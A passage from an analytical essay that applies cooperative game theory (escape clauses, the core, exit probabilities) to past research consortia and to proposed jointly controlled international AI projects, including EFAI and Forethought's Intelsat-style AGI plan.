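Let B be what a government gains by breaking its promise this period, k the penalty for using the clause, and K the penalty at which it would be indifferent between using the clause and leaving for good. If k is no higher than K, the government keeps its promise when B is below k and otherwise uses the clause, so it never leaves, however strong the pressure. If k is above K, the clause is useless, and the government leaves once the pressure is strong enough.

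To apply this to a consortium, suppose that C's future membership is worth 10 to it, so K is 10. C's choice each year then depends on the penalty for missing a payment:

| What C gains by not paying this year | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary year) | Misses the payment | Pays | Pays |
| 7 (budget crisis) | Misses the payment | Misses the payment | Pays |
| 15 (severe crisis) | Misses the payment | Misses the payment | Leaves |

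A penalty of 0.5 is so low that C never pays its share. A penalty of 12 works until the severe crisis, when it drives C out. A penalty of 4 is better than either, because C pays in ordinary years and stays a member in bad ones. When Congress refused to pay for ITER in December 2007, the penalty seems to have been close to the one in the left-hand column.

Rosendorff and Milner support their argument with figures on how often firms ask for protection. American firms never averaged more than 11 escape-clause cases a year, while the average for two cheaper kinds of trade law peaked at 92 a year in the early 1980s. This fits their prediction, but the laws differ in more than cost. Firms use the cheaper ones to complain of unfair foreign pricing or subsidies, and the escape clause requires stronger proof of injury.

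An escape clause in a consortium would also need a reserve fund, which the penalty would help refill. When a country raises a tariff, its partners lose some exports, but when a consortium member misses a payment, the builders may have to stop work. A penalty doesn't help in the earlier case where C has lost interest, because C was barely willing to pay 15 and any extra charge would make it leave.

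The clause itself might also increase the pressure. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* argues that models of trade agreements miss important effects if they treat political pressure as coming only from outside the agreement. If a finance ministry knew that C could miss a year for a small penalty, it might cut the consortium's funding whenever it needed savings. That is a reason to set the penalty higher than past crises alone would suggest.

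### The chance that everyone stays

Small yearly risks add up quickly in a project with several members. If each of n members has a chance p of leaving in any year, and all these chances are independent, the probability that every member is still there after t years is

(1 − p)ⁿᵗ

For three members and ten years the exponent is 30:

| Each member's yearly chance of leaving | All three remain after ten years | At least two remain |
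|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 28% |
| 5% | 21% | 65% |
| 2% | 55% | 91% |
| 0.35% | 90% | Over 99% |

These rates are illustrative. Even 2% is about 40 times the rate for treaty bodies, though leaving a treaty body saves far less money. The table is more useful for comparing designs. If a reserve and an escape clause prevented half the exits, a 10% risk would fall to 5%, and the chance of keeping all three members would rise from 4% to 21%. Founders could do more good by making sure that any two members can finish the machine, because even at a 2% risk the chance of keeping all three is only slightly better than even.

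A recession can hit all the members at once, so their risks are probably not independent. Suppose that one year in five is bad, and that each member then has a 34% chance of leaving, compared with 4% in other years. The average is still 10%, but the exits cluster in fewer years. The chance that all three remain after ten years therefore rises from 4% to 7%, while the chance of losing at least two in the same year doubles, from 2.8% to 5.7%. If the members always left together, the chance that all three remain after ten years would be 35%.

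Rosendorff and Milner assume that shocks are independent, and say that correlated shocks would not change their main result. Correlated shocks matter more for a reserve. A and B can't top up the fund for C if their own parliaments are cutting budgets, so the members need to fill it in good years. They also have to decide how to share a fund that is too small to meet everyone's needs. Habis and Herings, in *Stochastic bankruptcy games*, test several well-known rules for dividing too little money among claimants when both the money and the claims are uncertain. Of these, only the rule that gives everyone the same amount, up to the size of their claim, is stable.

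One exit can also raise the risk of another, since the remaining members have to pay more. The yearly risk for A and B would then differ from what it was at signing.

### What the others do after an exit

The value of leaving often depends on what the remaining members do, although it has not in the examples so far. After Britain left Airbus in 1969, Hawker Siddeley could go on making the wings only because France and Germany still built the aircraft. Economists call such effects externalities, and model them by making a coalition's value depend on how everyone else is organised. They replace v(S) with V(S, π), where π lists the groups into which all the players have divided themselves.

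The core then depends on how a departing group expects the others to respond. Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, study this for countries that pollute one another. Earlier work often assumed that the others would do whatever hurt the departing group most. Hardly any group would leave under that threat, so the core becomes very large. In one model of acid rain, it contained every efficient outcome and so could not help choose among them. Chander and Tulkens ask why the others would carry out such a threat when it might harm them too.

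Chander and Tulkens assume instead that when a group S leaves, the remaining countries split up and each does what is best for itself. The members of S reduce their pollution until the cost of cutting one more unit equals the harm it does to all of S. Each outsider counts only the harm to itself. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither S nor any outsider can gain by changing its own policy alone. Economists call the resulting set of stable divisions the gamma core. Chander and Tulkens prove that in their model it always contains at least one division, which they construct using payments between countries.

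A footnote concedes that this builds in some pessimism, because the departing group would generally do better if the outsiders stayed together. To see how much this matters, return to the machine that costs 100 and is worth 45 to C. Suppose that A and B would publish their results if they built it jointly, giving C a free benefit of 15, but would keep them secret if each built its own. C's options are:

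- to stay and pay 33⅓, for a gain of 11⅔;
- to leave while A and B carry on together, for a gain of 15;
- to leave while A and B split up, and then build alone for 40, for a gain of 5.

If q is the chance that A and B carry on together, leaving is worth 5 + 10q to C on average. C stays as long as q is below two-thirds. Under Chander and Tulkens's assumption, q is zero, so C stays. If C expects the others to carry on, it leaves unless they cut its share to 30 or less.

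C has good reason to expect that. A and B can build together for 80 but would pay 110 separately, so splitting up would cost them 30. *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander, 2003) defends the assumption by supposing that groups can break apart and merge freely, and care about where they end up. A and B might then split for a while if that would bring C back. Firms in a cartel could perhaps do this, but two governments with a half-built machine would find it difficult.

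The same assumption matters for cartels. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) finds that a cartel of any number of firms can be stable if the firms expect it to dissolve when one leaves. If they expect no reaction, it is stable only when there are few firms, demand is fairly low or their costs differ widely.

*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) lets each group assign its own probabilities to what outsiders will do, as C did with q. It studies games in which all players are alike. When outsiders' cooperation helps a departing member, an equal split among three players is stable if each thinks the other two are sufficiently unlikely to stay together without it. For larger groups, the result requires members to think that outsiders find it harder to stay together as their number grows.

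These beliefs don't have to be correct. A consortium may hold together because every member wrongly thinks the project would collapse without it, until one leaves and the project continues. Founders therefore face a trade-off in letting any two members finish the machine. The rule protects the project from a shock to the third, but each member then expects the others to carry on without it, which makes leaving more attractive when the results are easy to share. If the departing member would lose access to the machine, the same rule makes leaving less attractive.

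### What the models still leave out

Each player in these models bears the consequences of its own choices, but a minister often doesn't. Suppose C's science ministry counts only a third of the machine's benefit. If the machine is still worth 45 to C, the ministry counts only 15, so it refuses the second payment of 16⅔. To A and B this looks the same as a real loss of interest, but C as a country would lose 28⅓ by leaving.

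A modeller can deal with part of this by making the ministry the player. Similarly, the governments in Rosendorff and Milner's model maximise political support rather than national welfare. But a division that is stable for ministries may still be bad for their countries. The modeller also has to know who will decide. In 2009, an analyst of Austria's membership of CERN would have needed the science minister's payoffs in early May and the chancellor's two weeks later.

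The other gap is that the probabilities may be unknown. Suppose each member's yearly risk of leaving is either 2% or 10%, with equal likelihood. The chance that all three remain after ten years is 55% at the lower rate and 4% at the higher one, which averages to about 29%. Using the average risk of 6% instead would give 16%, which is too low. Even the correct calculation assumes that we know the two rates and how likely each of them is.

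Grabisch and Lorenzini survey models that need less information. One, by Bossert, Derks and Peters, uses no probabilities and compares plans by how well each group does in the worst state. Grabisch and Lorenzini's own model uses belief functions, which can distinguish a member who thinks two outcomes equally likely from one who has no idea how likely they are. But when members hold different beliefs, the model gives only a condition that a stable contract must meet, not one that guarantees stability.

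Some plans depend less on the odds than others. The schedule in which C pays 18⅓ and then 15 keeps C from leaving whether the chance that the machine's value to it falls is 5% or 35%. C gains on average from joining as long as that chance is below about 39%, so the members don't have to agree on the exact risk if they agree it is below that limit. But they do have to foresee how far the value might fall. If they plan for 15 and it falls to 12, C leaves even though A and B would have accepted a payment of 11.

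## What this means for a jointly controlled AI project

No group of governments yet builds the most capable AI models together, but one group has said it will try. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. They plan to pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office.

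Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory with €800 million of private pledges over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion, presumably because it includes the public computing time. It also reports that work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, at about the time France will elect a new president. But states that contribute hours on computers they already own don't need new money from parliament every year, so EFAI may be less exposed to budget votes than ITER.

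### What exists and what is only proposed

Europe's other AI projects are larger but involve less joint control. Krempl (2026) reports in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* that 19 EU countries plan to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the EU is also offering firms €10 billion to build seven data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hopes to attract another €20 billion of private money. Neither project commits the governments that help fund it to own and run a frontier model together.

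European governments launched EFAI partly because they no longer trust their outside option, which is to buy access to American models. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos and Fable, and barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). It later lifted both restrictions. At EFAI's launch in Paris, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, complained that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*).

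Governments have also discussed joint supervision. In September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and suggested a new international body to set standards and check compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The body would not build anything itself, and a joint development project that includes the United States has only been proposed.

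### The "Intelsat for AGI" plan

The most detailed proposal is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, which Western governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The proposal is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

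The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Other countries and large companies could join later. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join.

Members would invest in proportion to their equity, and governments would also vote on that basis. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for all countries that follow the rules. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes.

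The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The founders' consent is essential because the two-thirds vote could be very hard or very easy to reach, depending on which shares count. If unsold and non-voting shares count towards the total, the United States has 52% and needs another 14⅔ percentage points, while the other founders have only 15 between them. Until someone else buys voting shares, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block a decision. If only the founders' shares count, the United States has 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, and can reach two-thirds alone. However, the draft treaty in the plan's appendix leaves out the requirement for the founders' consent.

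The plan also has physical safeguards against an American takeover of the project once it has produced AGI:

- **Data centres.** Half the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.
- **Kill switches.** The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut the data centres down.
- **Divided weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and nobody can run it without them. The project would encrypt them and give each founder a part, so that only six founders together could unlock them.

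The plan does not specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If one could, a government in trouble at home could stop the whole project without leaving it. Dividing the weights may not fully protect them either. A working model needs its weights in usable form on the chips, so whoever seizes the building might be able to copy them unless the hardware prevents it. Forethought includes divided weights only "if technically feasible".

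Under the draft interim treaty, members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's permission. Non-member countries that made the same promise would get cheap access to some models, a small share of the profits and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude all other countries from AI-related trade. Members would replace the treaty within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft contains no withdrawal clause, notice period or rule for missed payments.

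### How Intelsat's shares changed

Intelsat based each country's votes on its use of the system, at first estimated from its international telephone traffic. The American share in 1964 was probably 61%, although Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives it as 60.1%. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, reducing the founders' shares in proportion. A 60.1% share would then have fallen to 49.9%, below the 50.5% minimum that the agreement guaranteed the United States.

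Important decisions needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American ones. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block a decision indefinitely.

The terms changed as the allies' alternatives improved. In 1964 the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology, so they accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat. By then Intelsat had grown from a small group of allies to about 80 members, and by 2001 it had more than 140.

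The new agreements let Intelsat members set up regional satellite systems without leaving, and by the 1980s Europe and the Arab countries had their own. A count of exits would miss this competition, which contributed to Intelsat's privatisation in 2001. The end of the Cold War also contributed, because the United States no longer needed satellites to win over developing countries. Both explanations therefore partly account for Intelsat's end.

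The most important difference between AI and satellites may be whether the leader expects its advantage to grow or shrink. In 1964 everybody expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so by promising to renegotiate later, the United States gave up influence that it expected to lose anyway. If it expects its lead in AI to grow, it has much less reason to make such a promise.

### Buying shares instead of joining a treaty

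The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed an alternative called open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world would buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. Some shares could carry extra votes, perhaps only for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI. Bostrom points out that today's arrangements already resemble this model.

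A government that lost interest would sell its shares. Work would continue, and no parliament would have to approve a yearly payment, so exit would be less disruptive. It would also be less tempting, because the seller would leave with money but not the model.

The risk instead lies mainly in the host country. Its government could tax away the profits, seize the company or keep the best models for itself. The restrictions of June 2026 show that a host can cut off foreign users without changing anyone's shareholding. Bostrom's plan depends mainly on the host government's restraint, whereas Forethought's depends on nine governments continuing to cooperate.

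### One strong member and three weaker ones

A small example shows what would make such a project stable. Suppose a strong member, L, and three weaker allies, D, E and F, are considering a joint AI project. All figures are net gains. L could gain 60 alone, and each ally that joins adds 12, so all four could gain 96 together. Without L, the three allies could gain 15 by working together, but any one or two of them would gain nothing without the rest. This fits the view in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some choice.

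In the core, L must get at least 60 and the allies together at least 15. No ally can get more than the 12 it adds. L's share is therefore between 60 and 81. The table shows how that range changes.

| Situation | L alone | Each ally adds | Three allies without L | All four | L's share in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 60 | 12 | 15 | 96 | 60 to 81 |
| L pulls ahead | 84 | 6 | 15 | 102 | 84 to 87 |
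| L pulls further ahead | 90 | 4 | 15 | 102 | None |
| Cheap models improve | 60 | 12 | 33 | 96 | 60 to 63 |
| The allies can withhold vital equipment | 45 | 17 | 15 | 96 | 45 to 81 |

L's outside option sets the least it will accept from a joint project, and the allies' joint outside option sets the most they will give it. If L pulls far enough ahead, two separate projects are worth more in total than a joint one, so no deal can satisfy both sides (the core is empty). If cheap models get better, the allies need L less and can ask for more. Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and the cheap alternatives the "frontier premium", and an analyst should try to measure it first.

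The example also shows a problem with Forethought's 52%. If gains follow equity, L would get 52% of 96, or about 50, when it could get 60 alone. A 52% share satisfies L only if the joint project is worth at least 1.92 times what L could gain alone. Control of most decisions and access to foreign researchers might make up some of the difference. Still, the United States would have to believe that eight allies could nearly double the value of its AI programme.

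Allies could also make going alone less attractive. The Dutch firm ASML makes chip-manufacturing machines that nobody can currently replace, and Forethought suggests that supplier countries could threaten to withhold such equipment. In the last row, L's outside option is 45, which is low enough for a 52% share to be in the core. But if the suppliers carried out the threat, they would lose a large customer, and L could still use the chips it already had. The threat is therefore strongest before L has filled its data centres, so the suppliers should settle the terms early.

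These figures could go out of date before anyone signs. L's stand-alone gain has to rise by 40% to move from the first row to the second, which takes a year at about 3% a month. Intelsat's interim agreement came two years after the American law that authorised it, and its definitive agreements took effect four years after the first conference. If negotiations took that long, a division that was stable at the start could become unstable before they finished.

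### If the others continue, stop or race

A single figure for L alone also hides an assumption about what the allies do next. Suppose L gets 64 from the joint project. If it leaves, its gain depends on their response:

| What the allies do after L leaves | L's gain |
|---|---|
| They continue with a smaller project | 60 |
| They stop and buy access from L | 72 |
| They race L and cut corners on safety | 44 |

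L stays if it expects the allies to continue or race, and leaves if it expects them to stop. If L is unsure whether they will stop or race, it leaves only when it puts the chance of a race below 29%. The core depends on beliefs that nobody can check beforehand, as in the earlier models of exits that affect other players.

Threatening to race is a bad way to keep L in the project. L may not believe the threat, since a race would hurt the allies too, and a race would also endanger countries that had no part in the dispute. Threatening to build a capable second project is better, because the allies might want to build one. Forethought calls such a project an "Airbus for AGI". EFAI could be a start, but its €800 million is spread over five years, while Forethought estimates that, on current trends, the largest single training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

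A small member deciding whether to stay would weigh what it could still get from outside. Under Forethought's plan, a country that left but kept following the rules could buy access to the models the project chose to open, and would still be covered by the promise about its sovereignty. It would lose its votes and most of its profits. Outside the project, a country the size of the Netherlands would get about 0.04% of the equity for free, while an average founder other than the United States would pay for almost 2%. These benefits discourage outsiders from racing, but they also give a member's finance minister a reason to question paying for membership.

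### Elections, courts and companies

The cost alone would make the project vulnerable to domestic shocks. If the members split the cost of a $1 trillion training run in proportion to their equity, the United States would pay $520 billion, which is 80 times its estimated total bill for ITER. Congress refused a $160 million payment for ITER in 2007. The other founders would pay about $19 billion each on average. Profits from earlier models could cover part of the cost, but only if the project had already succeeded.

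An interim treaty that lasted until 2045 would also have to survive five American presidential elections, starting in 2028. A president might be able to damage it without Congress. In 2026, the US government imposed and lifted its restrictions on foreign access to AI within a few months. Partners in a joint project could face similar reversals, even if every legislature kept funding it.

Courts can stop a government from complying with an international agreement even when it wants to. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court annulled parliament's approval of the European Unified Patent Court because fewer than two-thirds of its members had voted for it, and parliament had to vote again. An AI treaty that gave foreign governments kill switches on German soil would invite a similar challenge. In the United States, a company that could no longer train frontier models might sue for compensation.

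The companies may be the hardest players to include. Forethought's project would hire one or more of them to build the models, but a company can refuse, ask for more money or lobby against the treaty. Suppose L could gain 60 with the help of a leading company and only 20 without it. If there is only one such company, it can claim up to the 40 it adds. If two are equally good, L needs only one of them, so in the core neither can claim anything beyond its costs.

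The project therefore needs to keep at least two capable developers. That conflicts with its aim of a monopoly, because a company that loses the first contract and is barred from training frontier models elsewhere will soon stop being a credible replacement for the winner. France similarly lost its choice of fighter designers when Dassault took over Breguet. Letting companies buy equity might reduce their opposition, but a small stake would not satisfy the company that lost the contract.

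### Which exit would end the project

Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2% chance of leaving in any year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that all nine remain after ten years is 16%. But the chance that at least six remain, which is enough to unlock the weights, is 94%. If the United States has to be among them, the chance falls to 78%.

Most of the risk to the project therefore comes from the United States, which would provide half the computing capacity, more than half the money and probably the developers. The evidence on treaty bodies that lose a founder is too imprecise to estimate how likely the other members would be to keep the project going if the United States left. They would have the other half of the data centres, and enough parts of the key to unlock the weights if they held complete encrypted copies. They could probably run the latest model for a while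 but would struggle to build the next one.

If a country that made essential equipment left, the effect would be slower. Existing data centres would keep working, but new ones would be delayed until members found a substitute. New Zealand's exit would hardly matter by itself. But if four small founders left together and took their parts of the key, the weights would be locked, even if the United States and four others stayed. The designers could prevent this by issuing new keys after each exit, but that would weaken a safeguard against the United States.

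### Where the remedies conflict

A project could combine flexible shares and side-payments with multi-year funding, notice periods and broad support among voters and opposition parties, but these remedies often conflict:

| Issue | If members leave for better alternatives | If domestic shocks drive them out | Where the remedies conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Recalculate them often | Fix the funding for several years | Each new share may need another vote in parliament |
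| Notice | End access to new work immediately | Allow a year to reconsider | A departing member can keep learning for a year |
| Contracts | Hire the best developer and compensate the others in cash | Spread work across countries and regions | Spreading work raises the joint cost |
| Missed payments | Impose a heavy penalty | Allow a pause and an easy return | An easy pause invites members to skip payments |

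Intelsat's way of allocating votes suggests an answer to the first conflict. Parliaments could approve a formula and a range once, and each member's share could then move within that range without another vote. For example, L's share might follow its use of the project's computers but stay between 50% and 65%. The formula would have to track what members could do outside the project, and computer use tracks that only roughly. Parliaments would also need to approve enough money for the top of the range.

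Separating membership from access solves the second conflict more cleanly. A member that gave notice could keep its seat for a year but lose access to new weights and research on the first day. If its next government cancelled the notice, access would resume. At the growth rate of 3% a month, a member that kept full access during the year would leave with something worth about 40% more than what it had when it gave notice.

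It is harder to compromise on how contracts are shared. A project that pays firms in every member country will have more defenders in every parliament, but it may fall behind a leader that uses only its best laboratory. Because L's outside option matters most, the founders should probably keep the technical work concentrated and spread other benefits, such as data centres and cheap access for public services. That gives L a reason to stay and gives politicians elsewhere benefits to show their voters.

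The right priority also differs between members. L has a real alternative to staying, so its share has to keep up with its progress. The smaller allies have poor alternatives, so multi-year funding and an affordable penalty for missed payments would do more than a discount to keep them in.

### Where the comparison with past consortia fails

A member of a jointly controlled AI project might leave with a copy of the weights while the remaining members keep theirs, whereas no member of CERN can leave with a copy of the accelerator. This undermines the main reason cost disputes in past consortia ended in new terms, which is that leaving cost more than staying. The member in the earlier example stayed because finishing cost 27 and leaving cost 42. If a copied model cut the cost of leaving to 14, the member would leave.

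Members of an ordinary consortium have the least reason to leave when the machine they are building is nearly finished, but a member that can copy an AI model has the most reason to leave just after a success, when the copy is most valuable and the next bill is about to arrive. The copy loses value as better models appear, and it is of little use to a country without enough chips to run it. Encryption can protect the model's weights better than know-how, because engineers remember what worked after they go home.

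Military gains are another problem for side-payments, which work when members can divide a total. Some of what a government wants from AI is an advantage over other governments. If a model makes L more secure by making D less secure, the gain that L might share with D is partly D's own loss. Allies have less to fear from each other than rivals do, which is one argument for a small group of founders. But even Intelsat, a mainly commercial project among allies, had trouble getting technical information from American military satellite programmes because of US export controls.

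AI may also change faster than public budgets can. A ministry usually requests money a year or more before spending it, and by then the project may need different chips or a much larger training run. Multi-year funding protects the project from an election but can tie it to an old plan. The limit of 10²⁷ operations could also become outdated. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a model at the limit today would need about a tenth as much in just over three years, and any member could then train it without permission. Forethought's proposal would let the project change the limit, but the project would have to do so repeatedly and in time.

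### What the core can and cannot answer

An analyst can use the core to reject a bad proposal without knowing exactly what AGI is worth. To test the 52% share, for example, the analyst only needs to judge whether the joint project would be worth at least 1.92 times what the United States could gain alone. The calculation also shows that the first estimates to update are the leader's prospects alone and the allies' prospects without it. If a proposal fails under every plausible estimate, the founders should change it before they ask any parliament for money.

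The core can't provide those estimates, and the people who know most about a company's progress have reasons to exaggerate or hide it. The core also can't show whether a legislature will pay, a court will object or a president will use a kill switch. Answering those questions requires separate evidence about who decides in each country and what they stand to lose.

The core also does not account for harm to people outside the project. Most people live in countries that would not be founders, and a reckless project could harm them even if it divided its gains so that no member wanted to leave. Founders should therefore not make exit as difficult as possible. A member that discovers a serious danger may need to withdraw its computers and its part of the key, even though its departure would be a failure by the core's standard.
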